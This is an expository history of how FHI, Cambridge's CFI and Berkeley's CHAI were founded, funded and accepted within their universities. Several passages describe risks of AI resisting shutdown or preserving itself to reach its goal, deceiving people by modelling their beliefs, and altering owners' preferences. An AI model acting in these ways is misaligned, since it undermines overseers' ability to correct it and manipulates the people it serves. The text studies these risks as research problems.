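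In its December 2015 advertisement, FHI said it regularly collaborated with "key industry groups" in AI, and it expected the new safety researcher to know the people and current research in both industry and universities. By March 2017, FHI and Google-owned DeepMind were working together on technical safety problems. Open Philanthropy counted this as a reason to fund FHI because it considered DeepMind one of the leading developers of AI. Safety methods are more likely to be used in real systems if the people who build those systems help design them. But Open Philanthropy did not treat this benefit as proven, and it planned to ask later how FHI's collaborations with companies were going.

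### Scholars and doctoral students

Posts at FHI attracted many applicants, but staff often felt that the applicants were too attached to narrow topics and had too little interest in connecting their research with anyone else's. FHI therefore decided to train people itself, and in 2018 it launched the Research Scholars Programme under Cotton-Barratt. The programme gave young researchers two years at the institute to learn and contribute to its work. Open Philanthropy's grant covered the programme's costs until 2021.

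FHI began offering doctoral scholarships in the same year. It could not award degrees, so it funded students whom other parts of Oxford had admitted and whose research was close to its own. The 2018 donation fully funded up to eight. Over time the scholars came from subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. FHI encouraged them to join its research, which gave the small institute contacts across the university that it could not have made through appointments alone.

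### Working at FHI

As the institute grew, Bostrom let staff start their own groups and run them with wide autonomy. One group worked on biosafety and another on population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism also ran the Global Priorities Project, which studied how governments should choose between policies and handle unprecedented technological risks. Most researchers still had short contracts, but the pressure to publish in conventional academic journals eased over the years.

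Bostrom guarded his own time as carefully as theirs. He arrived in the afternoon, made a vegetable smoothie in the kitchen and worked into the small hours. Staff knew that the kitchen was the only place to catch him. Tanya Singh, who worked on FHI's operations team for five years and was his assistant for a time, told Ough that she had knocked on his door seven or eight times.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, was concerned that this arrangement left junior researchers without much attention from a senior academic. He thought more guidance might have helped them choose better projects or carry them out better. He also believed that much of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom himself, whose salary other funders already paid. If so, doubling FHI's budget would not double its results. Beckstead accepted that Bostrom had deliberately chosen how to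 spend his time and that the choice might be reasonable. The programmes under Dafoe and Cotton-Barratt gave some new staff a senior person other than Bostrom to work with.

The growth also put a heavy burden on the administrators. Bostrom recalled that Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, first came as a volunteer to help with the most basic office tasks. He also recalled that Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. By October 2019, when FHI drew up a floor plan of its offices at their most crowded, visitors were working in the main meeting rooms. Sandberg often did not reach his desk in the morning because colleagues drew him into conversation on the way.

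## Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2015–2017

Three years after announcing CSER, the University of Cambridge won £10 million for a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which would work only on AI. The money came from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds British academic research in almost every subject except medicine. The grant was to last ten years, while most researchers at FHI and CSER had contracts for two or three.

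### A competition for "disruptive" ideas

The Leverhulme Trust announced its first competition for research centres on 10 December 2014. Each winner would receive up to £10 million over ten years, according to the *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015). The Trust wanted bold, "disruptive" research that drew on several disciplines and could transform understanding of a topic important to society. It would accept somewhat higher risk than usual. Each British university could lead only one bid.

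*Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a research manager, describes the effect of that limit at one university. Academics there put forward ten proposals, and a panel from across the university had to choose one to send to the Trust. The guidelines gave the panel little help. They required a centre to have no equivalent anywhere in the world, but also to have realistic plans. When the manager rang the Trust to ask what "disruptive" meant, the staff were surprised by the question. Cambridge could also submit only one bid, so the university had to select the AI proposal before it could compete with bids from elsewhere.

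The University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* gives fuller rules for the second competition, and the rules for the first were probably similar. At least 75% of the money had to pay for research staff, including postgraduate students and replacement teaching. The Trust did not pay overheads, so the host university had to supply the offices. A centre could not duplicate existing work on a similar scale. The Trust would review each centre partway through and not normally fund it again.

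### Why a general charity paid for AI research

CSER wrote the proposal with its host, the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, led CSER's part of the work. Huw Price said that a bid combining four universities and many disciplines could not have succeeded without CRASSH (University of Cambridge, 2015).

Until then, research on the long-term risks of AI had relied heavily on donors who already worried about them, such as Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The Leverhulme Trust had much wider interests. Its newsletter reporting the award also described new grants for research on Raphael's drawings, how drops of liquid skate over thin films of air, and the philosophy of nothingness (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). The other three winning centres were to study forensic science, the design of new materials and ways to limit climate change.

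The newsletter's one sentence on CFI describes it as a centre that will develop a new interdisciplinary field on AI's long-term impacts. Such a plan fits the Leverhulme Trust's general criteria, which its *Trustees’ Annual Report* (2021) lists as originality beyond the gradual development of one discipline, importance for later research, significance outside a single field, and merit in both the research design and the people. A well-planned proposal to create a field could meet all four even if superintelligence never arrived, so the trustees could find the subject worth ten years of research without sharing Tallinn's fears.

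The Trust was also interested in good projects that Britain's public research councils would find too risky or too interdisciplinary, according to *Notes from Leverhulme Visit October 2013* (2013), a university's record of a talk by the Trust. CSER had already failed to win grants from one of those councils and from the European Research Council. Its subject had no home discipline, which hurt those applications but helped the application to the Trust.

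CFI's grant was about 9% of the £110 million that the Trust awarded in 2015, but it was large for the field. At roughly $15 million, it was more than double what the Future of Life Institute planned to award that year, though it had to last at least three times as long. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes the grant's long duration as one of its main attractions, because able researchers could now expect to build lasting careers in the subject.

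### The hub and its spokes

The plan followed a "hub and spoke" model, in which one university leads and others run parts of the research. Price directed the hub in Cambridge, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning, as his deputy. Nick Bostrom led the spoke at Oxford's FHI, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley. CFI was to be independent of CSER but work closely with it.

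The announcements of December 2015 gave the total grant but not each university's share. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the money would let FHI expand its own research significantly. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to pay for about ten postdoctoral researchers in Cambridge, Oxford, London, Berkeley and elsewhere. An even split among the four universities would have given each two or three. If the 75% rule already applied, at least £750,000 a year went on research staff across the whole centre.

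CFI's first task was to find an executive director, and it chose Stephen Cave, a philosopher, writer and former diplomat. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most research posts to begin in April 2017, so the centre opened with its leaders in place but few of its researchers.

### The first projects

CFI planned seven projects for its first three years. Price counted ten in a later article for European philosophers of science. Each project had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. Nine early projects appear on CFI's website, though the centre has revised some of the descriptions since 2016.

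The value alignment project was about how to stop AI systems from accidentally acting against human values. Leverhulme CFI's *Value Alignment Problem* names FHI and Russell's Berkeley centre, CHAI, as the project's leaders. FHI's examples included learning systems that do not resist being switched off, and systems that must give something up to find out how well they are doing. A household robot, for instance, might have to ask its owner whether it had tidied a room properly. Each question would take up the owner's time, so the robot would need to judge when asking was worthwhile.

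Adrian Weller led the project on trust and transparency, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). The University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency* divides the project into three parts. In the first, researchers would look for ways to explain the decisions of systems such as neural networks, which learn a task without following steps that a person can easily read. In the second, they would try to make systems reliable in conditions unlike those of their training. One idea was a system that detects when its surroundings have changed too much, raises an alarm and switches to a safer mode. The third part concerned machines that can infer people's beliefs and goals, an ability that might make them better partners but also better at deceiving people.

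Researchers studying kinds of intelligence wanted to map the possible forms of intelligence in animals, machines and combinations of the two. Cave explained why in an interview with Harry Armstrong (2017), *AI: what's the worst that could happen?*, published by the British innovation charity Nesta. He said people tend to treat human intelligence as the standard, but a machine can be extremely good at one kind of reasoning and extremely bad at another. Leverhulme CFI's *Kinds of intelligence* presents the map as a way to predict more accurately when artificial general intelligence might arrive and what good or harm it might do. Google DeepMind and Vicarious, an American AI company, were partners in this work.

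Leverhulme CFI's *Agents and Persons* lists four questions:

- What can corporations and nations, which are familiar agents that are not human, teach people about the range of possible machine agents?
- Will AI systems always be tools, or will some become persons with interests and rights? Tools might be easier to control, but a machine with moral judgement might look after people better.
- How will capable machines affect people's sense of themselves, for example if they take over much human work?
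- If an AI system can rewrite its own software, can anyone be sure that it will keep its original goals? Any solution to value alignment would depend on the answer.

A project on science and value dealt with the value judgements in research on intelligence. As an example of why these matter, Cave told Armstrong that Western philosophers have long argued that the intelligent should rule, so a definition of intelligence can help decide who holds power and who has rights.

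The other four projects dealt with institutions and forecasting. One was about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. CFI wanted to bring people concerned about these weapons together with experts on international law and the history of arms control. Leverhulme CFI's *Autonomous Weapons* also raises the wider legal question of whether a machine should ever make an irreversible choice. This has to be decided because the law, which has long covered delegation between people and institutions, has assumed that humans will make the final choice.

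The project on policy and responsible innovation started from the 2015 open letter on AI research. Scientists and companies in other fields had also promised to develop technology responsibly, with mixed results, according to Leverhulme CFI's *Policy and Responsible Innovation*. CFI's researchers would look for lessons in those efforts and study how companies could balance immediate commercial pressure against long-term problems. Leverhulme CFI's *Completed Projects* describes the remaining two projects. In one, political theorists and others asked what kind of politics could control AI and who would be accountable for its effects. In the other, researchers tracked possible breakthroughs in computer hardware, algorithms and neuroscience and tried to anticipate their social consequences.

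### Breadth and its costs

CSER's work on AI focused on catastrophe and superintelligence. CFI kept the long-term safety of AI at its core but added nearer-term problems and possible benefits. The University of Cambridge (2016) called it the first centre of its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term". On the Future of Life Institute's website, Ó hÉigeartaigh described CFI's remit as broader than CSER's work on AI, but in an otherwise similar post for effective altruists, *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*, he wrote "slightly broader". He may have wanted to reassure those readers, many of whom cared most about catastrophic risk.

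One argument for breadth is that near and distant problems overlap. Unpredictable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions may cause a driverless car to crash and could cause a disaster in a far more capable system, and researchers can study the problem in the car first. A broad programme could also attract people who were unsure about superintelligence. A lawyer, for example, could join the project on weapons without holding any view on whether machines would ever surpass people. Price called the projects the "root structure" of a new community.

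Cave made the more political argument that a public backlash was as big a risk as the technologies themselves. If sudden job losses turned people against AI, as many had turned against genetically modified crops, a government might ban driverless cars and society would lose large benefits. He argued that avoiding this required wide agreement about what AI was for, and he did not want to leave that question to "Silicon Valley billionaires alone".

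The applicants had another reason for their choice, since the competition demanded novelty. FHI and CSER already studied catastrophic risks from AI, so a third centre with the same remit would have been hard to present as new. It is unclear how far this affected the proposal, because Price and his colleagues also had intellectual reasons.

Someone whose main concern is human extinction could object that CFI spread a small team too thinly. It had ten postdoctoral researchers for seven to ten projects, little more than one each. Only the value alignment project was mainly about keeping control of advanced AI, although the work on reliability and on stable goals was also relevant. Lawyers and political scientists would probably have taken up autonomous weapons and democracy anyway as AI spread. Very few people were working on how to control a machine more capable than its makers, so each extra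 researcher on that problem might have made more difference.

This objection would be stronger if the £10 million had come from a budget for catastrophic risk. If Cambridge had lost, the Trust would probably have spent the money on another university's centre, perhaps in a subject far from AI. CSER and FHI also kept their own grants. The new centre was more likely to draw researchers' attention than money away from work on catastrophic risk, because Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh now had responsibilities at two centres, and Bostrom and Russell each had a spoke to lead.

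The difference in emphasis soon showed in public. Tallinn had spoken of dying in an accident with AI, but Cave told Armstrong in 2017 that he worried less about armed robots than about people losing their skills and sense of purpose. A family doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may end up typing in symptoms and reading out the result, and eventually nobody may know enough medicine to notice a mistake.

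### The opening

CFI opened on 19 October 2016 in Cambridge's David Attenborough Building. Stephen Hawking, an adviser to CSER, gave the main speech. In December 2014 he had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact* mentioned that remark when Cambridge announced the grant. Hawking had no part in running CFI, but he brought it publicity that few academic centres receive.

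The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* includes Hawking's full speech. He joked that people spend a lot of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so studying the future of intelligence was a welcome change. He saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers could in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. He said they might help end disease and poverty and repair some of industry's damage to nature. But he warned of powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for a few people to oppress the many, and great disruption to the economy.

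Hawking then said that AI might develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. The machine in Bostrom's paperclip example could do harm without such a will. Hawking recalled that in 2014 he and a few others had called for more research, and said he was glad someone had listened.

Margaret Boden, a pioneer of AI research and a member of CFI's advisory board, spoke at the same event. She was enthusiastic about AI's uses in everyday life and in the study of the mind, but said its limitations posed "grave dangers" if people used it uncritically.

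## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016–2017

The University of California, Berkeley, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) on 29 August 2016. Philosophers had founded or led the centres at Oxford and Cambridge, but nearly all of CHAI's founders were computer scientists. Its leader, Stuart Russell, had co-written the standard AI textbook and had come to think the field was working towards the wrong goal.

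### Russell's path to AI safety

Russell described his career in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He learned to program at school in London, where taking a computer science course excused him from compulsory rugby. After a physics degree at Oxford he moved to Stanford, where his doctoral research in the 1980s led him to a problem with the idea of a perfectly rational machine. Such a machine would have to compare every sequence of actions it could take over the whole future, which no computer can do. Chess programs get around this by looking about a dozen moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions are.

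Russell later wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, who became head of research at Google. The first edition, from 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?", because Russell thought AI researchers had given the question little attention. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) counted almost 1,500 universities that used the book.

By 2016 Russell knew most of the people already working on AI risk. He had given the keynote at FHI's 2013 conference, and had drafted the open letter of January 2015 and signed it first. He also sat on the advisory boards of CSER, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute at various times.

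### The trouble with a fixed objective

Russell set out his main argument in early 2015, in his answer to Edge's question about machines that think. AI researchers usually define a good decision by its expected utility. A utility function rates how desirable each possible outcome is with a number. For each action, a machine multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability that the action will lead to it, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

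Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". Researchers had worked hard on predicting outcomes and searching through possible actions, but they took the utility function as given. If a machine did something terrible, they blamed the function and not the system. Russell found this a strange standard, since people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

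His favourite example was a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. Suppose its utility function gives 100 points for a meal and subtracts one for every minute the children wait. A trip to the shop takes an hour and scores 40. Cooking the cat takes 45 minutes and scores 55, because the function gives no value to the cat's life. A less capable robot might never identify the cat as food and would go to the shop. With the same utility function, the better search produces a worse result. Journalists liked the example, and the oldest item on CHAI's news page is an article from June 2016 about stopping robots from cooking cats.

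Russell's argument, like Bostrom's, does not depend on the machine being malicious. In a comment that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted on its website, he described the main concern as "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

Some critics thought AI could pose no danger for centuries. Russell replied that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example shows that a leading expert can be confidently wrong about what is impossible, but not that human-level AI was close. Russell himself thought two or three major problems remained, such as how a machine could plan in large steps like "book a flight" without working through every movement involved.

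Russell also collected weaker objections in slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2017). One was that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off, to which he replied, "as if a superintelligent entity would never think of that". Another was that designers could leave out human goals such as self-preservation. Russell answered that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it would have a reason to preserve itself even without being given that goal, an example of instrumental convergence. To those who feared that talk of risk would hurt funding, he cited nuclear power, genetically modified crops, tobacco and global warming, presumably as cases where playing down a risk had backfired.

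### Learning what people want

Russell's alternative in 2015 was for machines to learn values from people, possibly through inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a score, such as the points in an Atari game, and looks for the behaviour that will earn the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and works out what score that behaviour would maximise. A robot that sees its owner grind beans every morning, fiddle with steam and milk, and then look happy should conclude that the owner values coffee. Its goal would then be to help the owner get coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

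Russell admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed and that their values differ, but he was optimistic for several reasons. Books and films contain vast amounts of evidence about what people do and what others think of it, and machines could share what they learned. Companies would also have a strong motive to solve the problem, because the market for household robots would be ruined if one or two of them cooked a family's cat. And a risk-averse machine that began very uncertain about human values should question people at length before doing anything serious.

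The commercial argument applies only to mistakes that customers can see and that a company can survive. Russell told Quanta Magazine that he did not know whether a system that behaved well would continue to do so as it became more intelligent, or whether it would need ever more accurate values. His undated slides on the Future of Life Institute's website propose studying this by working out how much people could lose, given the size of the error in a machine's values and the machine's intelligence. If small errors did much more harm as machines improved, success with household robots would be little evidence that a superintelligent machine would behave well.

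In May 2016, three months before CHAI's launch, Russell called for a "fundamental reorientation" of AI towards "provably beneficial systems", according to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. He had told Quanta that he put "provably" next to "human values" to be deliberately provocative, because people may never fully understand their own values. He hoped to prove only that a machine with the basics right could not be very harmful.

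Russell used air traffic control as a model. Engineers can set cautious limits on how fast an aeroplane accelerates, then try to prove that a program will prevent collisions whenever the planes stay within those limits. Setting similar limits on what people might want is much harder. A machine that can rewrite itself adds another difficulty. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. If a machine could turn itself into any program, nobody could prove that every later version would be safe. Russell thought real systems might turn into a narrower range of programs, but said researchers knew little about this.

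### The founding grant

Open Philanthropy had discussed funding Russell's work with him several times. It made AI risk a major priority for 2016 and began discussing a new centre with him. It awarded Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years and published its reasoning, including a list of Russell's other funding. The Future of Life Institute's record of its grant to Russell, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, gives the exact amount of that grant.

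| Source | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 | Five years | $1.1 million |
| Leverhulme Trust | About $1.5 million | Ten years | $150,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $342,727 | Up to three years | At least $114,000 |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency | About $280,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
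| National Science Foundation, a US government agency (applied for) | $7 million to $10 million | Ten years | $700,000 to $1 million |

The Leverhulme money, about a tenth of CFI's grant, was for Berkeley's part in that centre. Russell had committed, or would soon commit, most of his existing funds. Unlike CSER's founders, he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, so whether CHAI would exist in 2016 depended largely on Open Philanthropy's decision.

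Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, roughly six times the average yearly value of Open Philanthropy's grant. A National Science Foundation award would have brought the combined funding to about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy set its own amount without waiting for the outcome, because the final deadline for proposals was in January 2017, the decision would take at least a few months more, and competition was fierce. There is no sign that the bid succeeded. In 2020 Russell described gifts from organisations and individuals as CHAI's primary support.

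### Why the funder wanted a centre

Open Philanthropy preferred funding a centre to funding just Russell's own research and his students because it wanted more people in the field. At a centre, researchers curious about AI safety would have colleagues to talk to and might make a career of it. Those already committed could spend more time on it and do better work. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish AI safety as part of machine learning and AI more broadly.

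Open Philanthropy supported this with an investigation, which it called unfinished, into how philanthropists had built earlier fields. Its staff had the impression that new academic centres were "a very common part" of the successful attempts. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because if failed attempts also began with new centres, then centres may simply be what donors tend to pay for. Open Philanthropy did not say how many failures it had examined.

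Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused as Russell on the risks it cared about, and it thought he had a good reputation throughout the field. This was a strong reason to fund him, but it also made the plan depend heavily on one person. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial money soon, and it expected that a long commitment would help him recruit. An American doctorate in computer science often takes about five years, so a five-year grant could support a student for most or all of a degree.

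### A forecast at even odds

Open Philanthropy also gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a "reasonably good reputation in the field" in the view of at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, Open Philanthropy had begun recording numerical forecasts only in early 2016, as an experiment to see how accurate its expectations were.

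The forecast came due in August 2018, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a result. Staff usually score a forecast when they consider renewing the grant, according to Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022). CHAI's renewal came in January 2021 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, 2021). By March 2022 staff had scored 743 of their 2,850 forecasts as true or false. Prieto published the totals and a few examples, but no score for CHAI.

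Open Philanthropy's forecast probably came true. CHAI's budget for 2019 was about $3 million, so its spending was likely near or above $2 million by August 2018. Open Philanthropy funded some of that growth itself, as from July 2017 it also supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate non-profit.

The condition on reputation was easy to meet, since one favourable adviser was enough. By the summer of 2018 CHAI's researchers had papers at several leading AI conferences, whose reviewers had no stake in the grant. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a later recommendation to donors, calls the investigators' reputation "very strong". This is not an independent opinion, because the recommendation draws on the work of Open Philanthropy's staff, including Daniel Dewey, who had moved there from FHI.

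Readers could have learned little about the forecaster's skill from a published score anyway. Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, because the difference is 0.5 either way. Only a large set of such forecasts can show whether about half of them come true. The average score for all the organisation's forecasts was 0.217, slightly better than answering 50% every time.

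### Eight founders at three universities

Russell recruited seven co-investigators and collaborators:

| Name | University | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Rational decisions by machines |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Robots that learn |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Interaction between people and robots |
| Tom Griffiths | Berkeley | Psychology and mathematical models of thought |
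| Bart Selman | Cornell | Automated reasoning |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | Reasoning about knowledge, and game theory |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Economic behaviour of AI systems |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan | Reinforcement learning |

All eight already held university posts in established subjects. Griffiths was the only psychologist, and none of them was a philosopher, although much of the proposed research was about human values. Open Philanthropy listed four topics the centre might study.

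If inverse reinforcement learning could draw on several kinds of source, such as text and video, a machine could learn from far more behaviour than it could watch in one house. Russell had suggested that it could learn from "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". Such evidence is harder to interpret than a morning routine. A crime novel, for example, describes many murders, and a machine would have to understand from the other characters' reactions that murder is bad.

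Another topic was how to define values using terms that a machine can only partly observe or that people have only partly defined. The examples were "health" and "death". A medical robot cannot observe health directly and has to infer it from signs such as temperature and blood pressure. Death is hard both to detect and to define, because doctors can restart some hearts and can keep a heart beating after the brain has died. A robot that treated a heartbeat as proof of life might keep a body going indefinitely.

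CHAI also planned to study the structure of human values and the consequences of people's inconsistency and limited ability to calculate. This brought Russell back to the subject of his doctorate. He estimated that a trip to give one conference talk takes over a billion small physical actions, far too many to plan one by one. People use rough plans and make mistakes, and a machine has to allow for this when it infers what they want. Owain Evans was working on this problem at FHI.

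The last group of questions was conceptual: what an ideal system of values would be like, how to trade one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over time. A robot that serves a family, for example, must sometimes disappoint one member. Stability matters because a machine that can influence its owner might change what she wants if that is easier than providing it. Russell acknowledged in 2020 that CHAI's early models assumed fixed preferences and that machines built on those models might freely alter people's wishes.

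Most of this agenda concerned how a machine could find out what people want. It was much narrower than CFI's, which included weapons, democracy and the future of work. It also included little on proving properties of machines that rewrite themselves, a subject Russell had discussed at length the year before.

### Students, a reading list and a workshop

Russell and Dragan had begun to interest students before the grant, through a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" that they taught in the spring of 2016. The course first drew Jaime Fisac, a student working on the safe control of robots, to CHAI's subject. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whom Russell, Dragan and Abbeel supervised, was already the lead author of the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which became the basis of CHAI's theory.

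At the launch, Russell told Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, that he hoped to find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs". Several of the early students came from related fields at Berkeley. Dorsa Sadigh came to CHAI from another laboratory through her work with Dragan. Rohin Shah had been studying the theory of programming languages and switched to AI safety when he joined in the autumn of 2017. Open Philanthropy had hoped a centre would encourage moves like Shah's. Fisac's interest is weaker evidence for its argument, because it began with a course Berkeley offered before CHAI existed.

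In November 2016, CHAI researchers posted a paper on machines that let people switch them off. In about December 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, CHAI published an annotated bibliography of recommended materials. Newcomers could use it to find the main work in a field that had no textbook. In May 2017, CHAI researchers posted a paper on whether robots should always obey.

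CHAI held its first annual workshop on 5 and 6 May 2017, with 30 participants. Russell described these meetings as a way to bring together professors, students and other researchers who wanted to reduce existential risks from advanced AI. The organisers chose participants mostly on the recommendation of past attendees and added some newcomers each year. This kept the discussion among people who already took the risks seriously, so the workshops did little to test whether CHAI could persuade anyone else.

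The centre had few staff of its own at first. Andrew Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch it but did not become its first research scientist until March 2018. Rosie Campbell, who had worked in research at the BBC, joined as assistant director in October 2017, more than a year after the launch.

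## How the centres won acceptance inside their universities

The centres took different routes into their universities. CHAI's founders were already professors when it opened, but Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow when Oxford agreed to host FHI. What counted as acceptance also varied. A university commits little by lending a centre its name or a seminar room. It commits more when a host faculty employs the staff and administers the grants for several years, and permanent posts are the hardest to win.

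| Centre | Senior sponsor | First large funder | Host or internal partner | Home discipline | What the university gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | James Martin, a donor | Martin, through the Oxford Martin School | Faculty of Philosophy | Philosophy | An institute for its new School |
| CSER | Martin Rees and Huw Price | Templeton World Charity Foundation, after a smaller gift from Jaan Tallinn | CRASSH, the humanities centre | None | Outside grants and news coverage |
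| CFI | Huw Price | Leverhulme Trust | CRASSH, which helped to write the bid | None | £10 million from a national competition |
| CHAI | Stuart Russell | Open Philanthropy | Computer science | Computer science | $5.6 million and a centre led by a well-known professor |

### Senior sponsors

Rees had led Britain's national academy of science, Price held a named chair in philosophy, and Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook. Their standing mattered because an interest in AI risk could harm a researcher's reputation. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to convert them to a religion. Senior professors could take up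 the subject without risking their careers, which gave junior researchers some protection.

A centre did not need a famous professor to get started, nor was having one enough to staff it. CSER had the most famous sponsors of the four centres but still waited about three years for its first postdoctoral researcher. FHI began with no academic of comparable standing behind it, but it had Martin, who, according to Sandberg, argued for the institute in person when he visited Oxford.

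Russell's reputation helped partly by attracting money. Open Philanthropy cited his standing among AI researchers as a reason for its grant. Berkeley already employed him to study AI, so he had less need than Bostrom or Price to persuade his university that the subject belonged there.

### Funders that academics respected

Price's grant applications are a rough test of how much the funder mattered. The European Research Council and a British research council both rejected CSER's early applications. The Leverhulme Trust then gave £10 million to a bid from the same university, again led by Price. The Trust's preference for work across disciplines is a better explanation for the different results than Price's fame, since he led all the bids.

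The test is imperfect because the subject's reputation also changed between the applications. CSER first applied to the European Research Council in January 2013, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the open letter on AI research. Bostrom won funding for FHI in the Council's 2014 competition, but he had also narrowed the question.

Academics who distrusted Tallinn's or Elon Musk's judgement could see from the Leverhulme and European awards that funders with no special interest in AI risk had also chosen these projects. But the awards did not mean that these funders shared the founders' fears.

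CHAI's founding grant brought no such endorsement. It came from Open Philanthropy, a new grantmaker that was public about its concern with AI risk. CHAI's acceptance at Berkeley depended much more on Russell's position.

### A school between the faculties

Most Oxford academics belong to a faculty, which judges their work by the standards of its discipline. FHI had philosophers, a neuroscientist and later computer scientists, and few of its papers fitted one discipline. But FHI was also part of the Oxford Martin School, which judged work differently. Sandberg writes that the School's director, Ian Goldin, wanted researchers to answer the "so what?" question of how their work could change the world. FHI found this easier to satisfy than a demand for papers in philosophy journals. The School also supported its institutes' efforts to reach governments.

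FHI had another ally in the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, where it had partly developed and whose offices it shared for years. The ethics of new technology was already a recognised subject there, so FHI could present its stranger questions as part of that subject. CRASSH played a similar role for CSER at Cambridge, though CSER's founders were better known.

FHI also changed how it described itself. In 2005 it announced on its website that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". By October 2008 its stated mission was to bring "excellent scholarship" to bear on big questions, which Sandberg calls blander. Caution towards the university may explain part of the change, but the boasting returned in 2011, while the School was still funding it.

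The School could give FHI money and a purpose, but the Faculty of Philosophy still employed FHI's staff, so FHI had to satisfy the faculty whenever it wanted to hire someone.

### Papers at AI conferences

FHI's papers at AI conferences were a good answer to practitioners who doubted that safety was a science, because reviewers could check an algorithm or a proof without accepting Bostrom's views about superintelligence. According to an FHI update, the institute also ran monthly seminars with DeepMind's safety researchers. CHAI's founders had less to prove, since they had published at these conferences throughout their careers.

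The universities did not first admit the centres because of their conference papers. FHI was several years old when it hired its first technical safety researchers, and Cambridge won its Leverhulme grant with a plan that included law, politics and philosophy. The papers mattered more for persuading computer scientists, whom the centres needed as colleagues and recruits.

The centres only partly persuaded computer scientists. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, but some academics still avoid its more dramatic claims. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that anyone who raises such themes at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A PhD student thought most AI researchers did not consider the problem. The interviews concerned machines that take over AI research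 and rapidly improve themselves. This is one of the field's most speculative subjects, and academics who find it absurd can still welcome a paper on reliable machine learning.

### Distant and present risks

CFI went furthest in connecting long-term risks to current problems. Price, its academic director and a co-founder of CSER, told other philosophers of science that CFI's technical work involved aligning AI with human values and making machine learning fair, trustworthy and interpretable, and that their own subject was "very well represented" in the centre. Philosophers could join without having a view on superintelligence, as could lawyers on the weapons project.

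The other centres also connected distant problems to present ones. FHI researchers studied jobs and insurance, CSER debated bird flu experiments, and Russell illustrated value alignment with household robots. This may have made each centre easier to defend, but its separate effect is hard to measure because almost all applicants for research money do the same, including those who fail.

### What the four cases had in common

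All four centres had outside money, at least one founder already employed by the university, and an existing department or centre willing to help. Most research centres have these advantages, so they explain how the universities could accept the subject but not why they did when others had not. The remaining factors differed between centres. For example, Russell's reputation could make up for the lack of a prestigious funder, and the Martin School could make up for the lack of a senior professor.

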